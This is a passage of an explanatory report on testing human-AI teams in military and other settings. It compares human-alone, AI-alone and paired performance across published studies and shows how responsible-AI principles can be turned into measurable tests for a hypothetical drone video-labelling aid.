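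Testers recruit 12 ordinary analysts, and each flies four one-hour simulated missions. Sectors stay fixed in two missions and can pass between the analyst and the aid in the other two. The link between drone and analyst works well in one mission of each kind and degrades in the other, with longer delays and unannounced breaks. Each mission has 30 vehicles in new places, and the order of missions varies between analysts. During every mission, haze settles on one of the aid's sectors and a radio call occupies the analyst for two minutes, so there is reason to hand over work in both directions. The missions with fixed sectors are a useful comparison because, in them, the analyst and the aid are not a team by Wojton and colleagues' definition.

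Every three minutes, a controller asks the analyst by radio which sectors are hers, and the software stores the aid's own record at that moment. Twenty calls about six sectors give 120 checks per mission. One mission with shifting sectors might produce these counts:

| | Aid's record gives the sector to the analyst | Aid's record gives the sector to the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst says it is hers | 50 | 9 |
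| Analyst says it is the aid's | 7 | 54 |

They agree in 104 of 120 checks, or 87%. In nine of the others, both had taken the same sector, which wastes effort. In the remaining seven, about 6% of all checks, each had left a sector to the other, so nobody was watching it.

The number of vehicles found could easily hide this gap. If each vehicle is visible only briefly, and 6% of sectors are unwatched at any moment, the chance that none of the 30 vehicles appears in an unwatched sector is 0.94³⁰, or about 16%. Faulty handovers would therefore cause no missed vehicles during the test for roughly one team in six, but would probably cause some later.

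The average number of vehicles found might be:

| | Good link | Degraded link |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sectors | 24 | 23 |
| Shifting sectors | 27 | 19 |

With shifting sectors, analysts find three more vehicles when the link is good and four fewer when it is poor. If the testers averaged the two conditions, shifting sectors would look slightly worse, and they might discard an arrangement that works well most of the time. With 12 analysts, they also need to check whether the difference could be due to chance. If ten of the 12 find fewer vehicles with shifting sectors over the poor link, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

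Testers can use the logs to see when the trouble starts and how long it lasts. The National Academies describe a method by Gorman and colleagues that measures the human and machine parts of a system before, during and after a disturbance. They consider the method promising but want more research to validate such methods. For the aid, unwatched sectors might rise from 2% before a break in the link to 15% during it, and still be at 8% five minutes after the link recovers. The team would not yet have recovered, perhaps because the analyst was still working out which of her offers had arrived.

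Testers can then lengthen the breaks step by step, from ten seconds to two minutes. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* similarly tests the team as a unit under increasing difficulty to anticipate where its performance will collapse. If the team loses one more vehicle at each step, its commander has some warning, but a team that copes with breaks of 30 seconds and fails at 40 needs a firm limit on when it may share sectors.

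If the logs show that lost messages cause most of the gaps, the developers could require whoever offers a sector to keep watching it until the other confirms the handover. A lost message would then leave the sector with two watchers instead of none. The testers would have to repeat the missions with the degraded link, because the new rule gives the analyst more to watch when her picture is worst.

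## Whether the human and the machine together do better than either alone

A human-machine team can hand over every search sector without a gap and still find fewer vehicles than the machine would have found alone. Measures of teamwork help explain a result, but to judge whether the team was worth forming, testers need to compare how the human alone, the machine alone, and both together perform on the same task.

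*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes human augmentation, in which the pair beats the human alone, from human-AI synergy, in which the pair beats either one alone. If an analyst is right on 70% of clips, the AI on 80% and the pair on 78%, the test shows augmentation but not synergy.

### The decision each claim supports

| Decision | Comparison needed |
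|---|---|
| Whether to give analysts the aid | Pair against analyst alone |
| Whether to let the aid work without an analyst | Pair against aid alone |
| Whether having both is worth the cost | Pair against the better of the two |

A programme that must keep an analyst in charge needs only the first comparison. A commander who can drop either the analyst or the aid needs the last one, and a trial can provide it only by also testing the machine alone, no matter how much the aid helps people.

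A human and machine together may still be required even if they score below the machine alone. Law or policy may demand that a person decide, or a commander may want someone who can answer for the result. SIGNAL Media quotes Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosts the Air Force's experiments with AI planning tools, as saying that a human will always make the final decision.

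Overall accuracy also gives every error the same weight, even when some do more harm than others. Suppose the aid alone makes 200 errors in 1,000 clips, and 40 of them label a civilian vehicle as military. The pair makes 220 errors, but only 15 are of that kind. If calling a civilian vehicle military does ten times as much harm as the opposite error, the aid's errors add up to 160 + 400 = 560 units of harm and the pair's to 205 + 150 = 355, so the pair is the better choice despite being less accurate.

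Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar argument about radiology and bail decisions, where rare errors can be extremely harmful. The argument holds only if the person catches those errors. Uber put an operator in its test car to catch rare failures, so testers also have to measure how well the person catches them.

Establishing synergy takes far more data than establishing augmentation. In the 200-clip test, the analyst was right on 70% of clips alone and 81% with the aid, while the aid alone was right on 80%. The pair was right on 40 clips that the analyst got wrong alone, and wrong on 18 that the analyst got right alone. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The pair was also right on 12 clips that the aid got wrong, and wrong on 10 that the aid got right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If those rates held, testers would need about 190 clips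 for an 80% chance of confirming the gain over the analyst alone, but about 8,600 for the same chance of confirming the one-point lead over the aid alone.

### What experiments have found on average

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis searched for work published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only original experiments that reported results for the human alone, the machine alone and the two together, with enough statistics to compare them. It excluded simulations. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

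The experiments used different measures, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation of analysts' accuracy is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
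| Pair against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations fell short of that standard in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. They did significantly better in creation tasks, where people wrote or made something, but their gain over the better of the two alone could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons.

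The results differed most according to whether the human or the machine did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues compare two of several tasks that one research team tested with the same experimental design.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the bird task, people probably knew when they were right. On the hotel reviews they did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. Yet the AI raised people's scores by 14 points on the reviews and nine on the birds, so a report on augmentation alone would have made the reviews look like the greater success. The video aid resembles the review case because it scores 80% against the analyst's 70%.

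The average may not apply directly to a particular system, because the meta-analysis mostly covers AI advice and provides little evidence about teams that divide the work. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as with the chess engine and the present video aid. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to human and AI in advance. Their average was positive, at 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

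The results also varied widely, and the researchers attribute about 98% of the variation in synergy to something other than sampling error. The experiments mostly scored accuracy on tasks researchers chose, and excluded any task that the human or the AI could not do alone. The researchers found signs that journals had published favourable results on augmentation more often than unfavourable ones, so 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for synergy.

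The baseline is also slightly biased against the pair. If an analyst and an aid each have a true accuracy of 80% and label separate sets of 200 clips, the higher of their two scores will average about 81.6%, because one of them will usually have been lucky. A pair that was also right 80% of the time would then appear to do 1.6 points worse than the baseline. This bias shrinks as the gap between human and machine accuracy widens, so it probably explains little of the loss where the AI was better.

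In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the comparison for generative AI, using almost entirely different experiments, and found the same pattern. Pairs did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so most experiments in the field still cannot show whether the pair did better than the AI would have by itself. Pairs did better where the human and AI divided the work, on both augmentation (the gain over humans alone, p = 0.005) and synergy (the gain over the better of the two, p = 0.031), though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

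AI agents searched for, selected and read the papers for this second synthesis. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The agents may have misread some experiments, but reproducing the earlier pattern by accident would have required many errors in the same direction.

### People asking a chatbot for medical advice

People using a capable model sometimes do no better than people without it. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants received medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do, for example see a family doctor or go to hospital. There were ten scenarios, according to Reuters'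 *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026).

Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, 2026). Controls used any source they liked, including an internet search. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, people with a chatbot identified relevant conditions in roughly a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%. The controls did about as well.

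The models had done well on standard tests without human users. Those tests give the model a complete question, but a patient at home has to decide what to tell it. Bean and colleagues found that participants often did not know what information the model needed. Slight changes in a question could also produce very different answers, and participants struggled to separate good advice from bad in replies that contained both. Missing information and misjudged advice therefore both contribute to the gap between the model's score and the pair's.

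Developers often save money by having a second language model play the patient, but this is unlikely to reveal the problem. A simulated patient lacks the uncertainty that caused the failures. It has the whole scenario in its instructions, tends to describe the relevant symptoms clearly, and may be better than most people at picking out the sound advice from a reply that mixes good and bad. Before relying on simulated users, testers should try the same scenarios with them and with real people, and check whether both leave out the same facts.

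The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or take more care over the answer. All three models are also old now. Newer ones may ask better follow-up questions, which could recover some of the missing information, but only another trial with people would show how much.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial, led by Lund University, is among the best evidence that AI and people can work well together. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) compared this with AI-supported screening. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious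 areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two methods. Their main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors find after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* adds that radiologists' reading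 work fell by 44%.

The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did. Headlines reported a 12% cut in interval cancers, but with about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 cases against 93, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance.

The higher sensitivity comes mainly from extra cancers found at screening. The published rates imply about 338 with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may have helped those women, but some might never have caused harm, and two years is too short to tell. The AI group also had 21% fewer large interval cancers and 27% fewer of the more aggressive types, which is encouraging.

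MASAI had no group in which the software worked alone, so it could not show synergy. It did show whether software and fewer readings can replace two radiologists for every woman, which is what a screening service needs to know. The arrangement also fits the pattern in the 2026 synthesis, because the software was used to direct second readings to where they were most useful. A unit with the video aid could copy this arrangement by sending open-ground labels to one analyst and woodland labels to two.

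### Programmers who felt faster

Users' impressions are a poor substitute for comparing work done with and without the machine. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR with 16 programmers working on large software projects they had known for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models of early 2025.

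Tasks took 19% longer when the researchers allowed AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. At the measured rate, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, while the programmers' later estimate implied 1 hour 36 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

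Because the programmers defined each task before the draw, they could not make AI look productive by splitting one task into several or writing longer code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warn against extending the result to other programmers or later models. With only 16 programmers, the interval for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39% more time. The trial tested augmentation in one setting and had no AI-alone condition.

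In August 2025 METR began a larger trial in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones used newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed the time per task as follows.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original programmers in the new trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

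METR considers the new data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made recruitment harder. Participants who ran several AI agents at once also had difficulty reporting how long each task had taken.

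The missing people and tasks are probably those that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true savings are larger than its estimates. This is plausible, but it rests partly on programmers' reports of their own speed, which the first trial showed to be misleading. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration", while the fuller account calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

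Any organisation that fields a popular tool may face the same difficulty. After a year with the video aid, analysts may refuse to label clips without it, or may label them carelessly. The unaided test before fielding helps to detect a later loss of skill, and it would also give testers a baseline that they may not be able to get afterwards. METR is also considering trials with fixed tasks, which would stop participants from choosing which work to submit.

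### The Air Force's planning experiments

In September 2025 the United States Air Force held the third of its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in Las Vegas. Six companies and one military team brought AI tools that generate plans ("courses of action") for problems such as striking a target or moving aircraft from a damaged base. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. DVIDS, the US military's media service, published the official results.

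| Condition | Time | Viable and tactically valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| AI alone | Up to 90% faster | 97% for the best tools |
| People with AI | Not given | Not given |

This comparison sets the best tools, at 97%, against people in general, at 48%. Choosing the best tools after the test inflates their score. If six tools each produced 30 plans and all were truly right 85% of the time, luck alone would raise the best score to about 93% on average. The official account gives neither the number of plans nor the other tools' scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the 97% is inflated. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%.

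The conditions were also hard on the people. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explains that the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. Both people and tools received about 20 pages of briefing, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the 97% tool had reworked all the data so that its software could process it. The setting was defensible, since a real war may well bring unfamiliar problems, but the result is little evidence of how experienced planners would perform on problems they know.

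It is also unclear who judged the plans, since Breaking Defense says only that the Air Force evaluated them. For a convincing comparison, the judges would need written criteria and no knowledge of whether a person or a machine had produced each plan. At least two judges should score the same plans, because if experienced officers disagree about which plans are viable, neither percentage means much.

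The table has no row for people and AI working together, which is the most important omission because the Air Force intends to use them that way. A pair needs time to check plans as well as generate them. If a tool produces ten plans in a minute and 97% of all its plans are viable, the chance that at least one of the ten is unviable is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. An officer who spends two minutes checking each plan will need 21 minutes in all, slightly longer than people took without the tool. Checking only the two most promising plans would take five minutes in all. The time saved depends on how people use the tool, which the published results do not cover. Generating plans is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the work.

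The earlier sprints came closer to measuring the human and machine together. In the first, battle managers worked through one scenario unaided, then a similar one with the new tools (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The team's average decision time fell seven-fold, but everyone did the unaided scenario first, so practice may have contributed.

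The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* says that the second sprint also compared people alone with people using AI, but it gives figures only for the software, whose accuracy was "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude, who was involved, was more cautious. He says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds, compared with 16 minutes for people, but that some of its plans were not completely viable. One kind of mistake was choosing an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud.

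The 2026 experiments have added little evidence that outsiders can check. In May, the Air Force linked three kinds of AI tool in one workflow. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team completed five or six taskings with the tool in the time one had taken a week earlier. By then the team had also had a week of practice, and the developers had changed the tools in response to operators' comments. Operators also served as expert evaluators, so some of the people judging the tools had helped to shape them.

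Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another sprint, in 2026, with runs both with and without the companies' tools. This is the right design for testing whether the tools help officers, but the account gives no scores from either set of runs. The sprints seem to help developers improve tools quickly, which may be their main purpose, but they are still weak evidence that officers plan better with AI than without it.

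### A call for all three conditions

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose an evaluation harness, software that connects to AI models, runs tests on them and records the scores. The programme is called MYSTIC DEPOT, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is a partner in it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026).

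The call requires testers to assess the stricter of the two claims, that human-AI teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone", as quoted by Peck, a correspondent for Defense News. Experts must be able to compare workload, usability and mission performance in all three conditions. The harness must also simulate stress and failing networks, run automated attacks on the models, and give no company's design an advantage.

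A harness with these features would have filled the empty row in the DASH 3 table. But the call is also for continuous testing of new models as they come out. A computer can score a new model alone overnight, but testing the pair takes longer because it needs trained people, who must learn each version and cannot repeat a scenario they remember. If the department adopts new models within 30 days, it will probably have plenty of machine-alone scores and few for pairs. A programme could reduce the work by reusing its human-alone results while the task and the training stay the same, but it would still have to retest the pair with each important new version.

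## Responsible AI policies: turning principles into tests

A human-machine team can perform better than either the human or the machine alone and still break the rules of the organisation that deploys it. The last of the five areas in the Department of Defense's guidebook is adherence to responsible AI policies, meaning the laws, directives and principles that govern how an organisation may build and use AI.

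Conforming to a policy means meeting its requirements, which is different from being safe or ethical. If the developers of the video aid never write a document that the policy requires, the aid does not conform, but it labels vehicles just as well. If the policy requires 55% accuracy over woodland and the aid achieves 60%, it conforms, but it would be dangerous if a commander chose targets by its labels. An aid that is safe and conforms could still be used in an unethical attack, because the requirements cover the tool and not the decision to attack. Testers can establish whether a system conforms and, to a large extent, whether it is safe, but they can only supply facts for judging whether its use is ethical.

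In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". The two overlap, since a system that fails unpredictably is neither responsible nor effective. But an aid could be operationally effective even if its developers had no right to the footage they trained it on, or if it mislabelled one community's vehicles far more often than another's.

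### The 2020 principles and the seven qualities

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI.

- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how the department develops and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant people understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
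- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

According to GAO, a 2021 memorandum added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, and a 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 tasks for the department's offices. The February 2025 guidebook lists seven policy documents, which differ in wording and scope. It draws seven qualities from them: a system should be safe, secure, effective, governable, accountable, traceable and reliable.

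The seven qualities do not include "equitable". The guidebook does call for testers to look for unwanted bias in the data, and the Department of Defense's manual still requires operational testers to evaluate all five principles. But a team that used the seven as its checklist could easily overlook bias, so the table below adds "equitable" back.

| Quality | What a test can show | What only documents can show |
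|---|---|---|
| Effective | How well users do the mission with the aid | Which missions the department approved it for |
| Reliable | Whether accuracy holds up across conditions and over time | What counts as a failure |
| Safe | How often errors lead to harm in realistic trials | Who accepted the remaining risk, and why |
| Secure | Whether testers can deceive the aid or break into it | Who had access to the training data |
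| Governable | Whether people notice misbehaviour and can stop it | Who has the authority to stop it |
| Traceable | Whether the documents match the delivered aid | Where the data came from, and whether the developers could lawfully use them |
| Equitable | Error rates for different groups | What the developers did to reduce bias |
| Accountable | Nothing directly | Who answers for each decision |

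The guidebook states that accountability for how a system is used "is not a T&E function". Commanders are accountable for that use, and testers help by describing the risks and limits commanders need to know. Governability needs separate tests in which people try to intervene.

### From a principle to a pass mark

To turn a principle into a test, a programme has to write a requirement that somebody can measure, choose a test, set the pass mark before the test starts and decide which evidence to keep. For the video aid, with invented pass marks, the result might look like this:

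| Principle | Measurable requirement | Test | Pass mark | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | At least 85% of labels are right over open ground in daylight | 300 random clips that the developers have never seen | At least 266 right | Clips, labels, true answers, model version |
| Traceable | The documents describe the delivered model | Compare the documents with the model and its training data | No unexplained mismatch | Documents, file codes, results of each comparison |
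| Equitable | The aid seldom labels any group's civilian vehicles as military | Count these errors by vehicle type and terrain | Under 20% for each group in each terrain, allowing for chance | Counts for every group, with the reason for choosing the groups |

The pass mark for reliability is set above 85%, at 266 of the 300 clips, because the aid could score well by chance. If its true accuracy were only 85%, it would reach that mark less than 5% of the time. Its true accuracy over open ground is 90%, so it would pass about four times in five. Reducing the risk of failing a good aid would require more clips.

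The aid would fail over woodland. The programme could retrain it or exclude woodland from its defined use. Excluding woodland would make the aid conform without improving it, so testers would then have to show that analysts notice when the drone enters woodland and stop relying on the labels.

Older measures of reliability work poorly for learned models. Engineers usually report the mean time between failures. At 120 labels an hour and 90% accuracy, the aid makes an error every five minutes on average, whether the errors are spread evenly or all 12 in an hour come together when haze settles. The Department of Defense points out that software does not wear out and that model errors are unpredictable in timing and size. It expects programmes to define new measures and keep the full history of results.

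They also have to define failure. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "without failure, under given conditions", but everyone expects the aid to make some errors. The programme might define a failure as any run of 100 open-ground labels with fewer than 80 right. At 90% accuracy, fewer than one run in a thousand would score that low by chance, so a single failure would be good reason to investigate.

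### Checking the cards against the model

Traceability depends on two documents, the model card and the data card, and the department's manual requires both in the test strategy. A model card describes the type of model, its intended use, its performance and its known weaknesses. A data card records where the training data came from, when and why they were collected, how the developers labelled and altered them, and any known limits.

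The guidebook treats a detailed model card as a good sign about the contractor. But even a careful, complete card can describe a different model from the one the contractor delivered. Testers can check for this mismatch in five steps.

1. They compute a hash of the delivered model, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and compare it with the hash on the card.
2. They repeat the card's own accuracy test. If the card reports 1,600 of 2,000 clips right, the delivered model should get the same number or very nearly so.
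3. They draw 200 training clips at random and compare them with the data card.
4. They search the training data for clips that also appear in the test, and remove any they find from the test.
5. They pick ten labels from the log and ask somebody outside the development team to trace each one to its clip, model version and training data.

Suppose the data card claims that a third of the training clips show woodland, but only 24 of the 200 do. The testers have then found both an error in the card and a likely reason for the aid's poor results over trees.

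A mismatch can have a harmless cause. If engineers compress the model to fit the drone's computer, they produce a new file, and its hash will not match a card written earlier. Repeating the accuracy test shows whether compressing the model reduced its accuracy. If the compressed model gets 1,540 clips right, its accuracy is 77% instead of 80%, and the developers need to write a new card.

### Measuring unwanted bias

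The most harmful bias in the video aid would be labelling some civilians' vehicles as military more often than others'. Suppose testers run the aid on 1,000 civilian vehicles and count how many it labels as military.

| | Cars | Pickup trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 20 of 600 (3%) | 2 of 60 (3%) |
| Woodland | 28 of 200 (14%) | 42 of 140 (30%) |
| Both | 48 of 800 (6%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |

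The overall rate is 9.2%, but the rate for pickups is 16 percentage points higher than for cars. Part of this gap comes from the terrain, because the drones filmed most of the pickups over woodland, where the aid does badly with everything. If the aid mislabelled pickups at the same rates as cars within each terrain, it would label about 22 of the 200 pickups as military, or 11%. Terrain therefore accounts for about 5 of the 16 points. The other 11 arise because the aid mislabels pickups more often than cars in the same terrain, and farmers who drive pickups under trees bear the risk.

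Pickups over woodland fail the 20% limit. Cars over woodland only just pass, since the 95% confidence interval around their 14% reaches 19.5%. The limit applies to each group separately because a rule that only capped the gap between groups would let the developers pass by making the aid worse for cars.

This test covers only the groups recorded in the data. The guidebook warns that bias against groups the data do not identify is particularly hard to detect. If nobody had noted which vehicles were pickups, testers would have seen only the 9.2%. Error rates for small groups are also uncertain. If the clips include 20 ambulances and the aid gets them all right, its true error rate on ambulances could still be about 14%.

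Fairness can mean equal error rates, but it can also reasonably mean equally dependable labels. Suppose that in two districts an aid recognises 90% of military vehicles and mislabels 10% of civilian ones. If half the vehicles in one district are military, 90% of the aid's "military" labels there are right, but if only 5% are military in the other, just 32% are right. When the share of military vehicles differs between districts, no imperfect aid can have both equal error rates and equally dependable labels. The programme has to choose between them, and analysts in the district with fewer military vehicles need to know how often a "military" label there is right.

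### How an assurance case joins the results

An assurance case connects such results in a single argument. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a method for the Department of Defense that starts from the overall claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The programme breaks this claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. It should also record what would undermine each claim.

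| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The aid is accurate enough over open ground | The 300-clip test | Clips all filmed in summer, for an aid used all year |
| Analysts do not rely on its labels over woodland | Logs from simulated flights | Flights with a lighter workload than in service |
| No group's vehicles suffer too many false "military" labels | Error rates by group and terrain | A group that nobody recorded |
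| The aid in service is the one that passed | Matching hashes | Compression or retraining after the test |

Readers can see from the argument how the results depend on one another. If engineers compress the model again after the test, the evidence on accuracy and bias applies to the tested version, which is no longer in use. Separate offices that each held one test report would still see a pass.

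Kapusta and colleagues give an example of a risk that separate security and safety reviews miss. Security testers may look for the usual weaknesses in a robot's software while a safety board checks its mechanical parts, but neither checks whether an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by feeding its sensors a misleading image.

The method has three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. A system counts as assured only when its stakeholders have enough confidence in the overall claim and have accepted the case for it. The method allows some risk, so somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. Maintaining assurance means retesting at set intervals and after events such as retraining. Existing reports on safety, security and ethics can serve as evidence, so the programme need not repeat tests.

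### Which policies apply in October 2026

The 2020 principles still seem to be in force, since GAO's October 2026 report describes responsible AI as the department's way of applying them. Their effect in practice is less certain. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, says of the 2021 tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day".

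The department's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 changed the emphasis of its responsible AI policy. In a passage on "clarifying" responsible AI, the strategy rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses (Department of War, 2026). It orders officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days, and the CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the strategy. It does not mention or repeal the five principles, so officials could keep them and rewrite the requirements beneath them.

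A supplier's usage policy can provide an extra, imperfect safeguard. According to War on the Rocks, Anthropic tried to restrict what the department could do with Claude. After the resulting dispute, the department raised the number of suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight in May 2026. Once contracts allow any lawful use, only the law and the department's rules limit what its forces do with a model, so the department's tests matter more.

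The strategy also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and makes the 30-day target for deploying new models a primary criterion for buying them. The Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive non-statutory requirements, probably including the manual's requirement to evaluate the five principles.

NSPM-11, signed in June, calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It makes commanders accountable for meeting their legal obligations. It set deadlines of about early September for a policy on governing AI in national security systems and early October for standard test methods. War on the Rocks objects that the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it.

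Civilian agencies instead follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to replace the 2024 memorandum listed in the guidebook. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its impact and continue to monitor it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so it would not apply to the video aid in military use, although under NSPM-11 the military rules should match it where appropriate. GAO notes in its work on generative AI that the Department of Defense is also exempt from the inventory in which other agencies publish their AI uses.

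The UK Ministry of Defence issued a directive, JSP 936, in November 2024. It applies the ministry's own five principles across a system's life: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each defence organisation must have a senior officer for responsible AI, and teams must assess and record a system's ethical risks. Riskier systems need approval from more senior people. An auditor could check the appointments, records and approvals from documents, but would need tests to find out whether the teams had judged the risks correctly.

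The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act could apply if the aid's maker sold a version for civilian use, for example as a safety component in road traffic management, a use the Act classes as high-risk. The maker would then need a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, documentation, logging, accuracy, robustness and security. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the maker does this check itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices go through the checks that already apply to them. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

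These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Evidence of how well the assessments work is therefore some years away.

### Objections and replies

Critics complain that such principles are too vague for any system to fail, and the wording on bias supports them. The 2020 principle calls for "deliberate steps", which a programme might satisfy with minimal action, such as a meeting. The department's 2024 manual instead defines equitable systems as "fair" and operating "in an unbiased manner", a standard that perhaps no system could meet. GAO also warned about inconsistent interpretation of the guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

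Attaching a number to a principle makes it specific enough for a system to fail, as the video aid did on pickups over woodland, but choosing the number is a judgement. The word "equitable" doesn't determine whether the ceiling should be 20% or 10%, and a programme under pressure may choose a ceiling it already meets. The programme should therefore set the number before anybody sees the results, and record who chose it and why.

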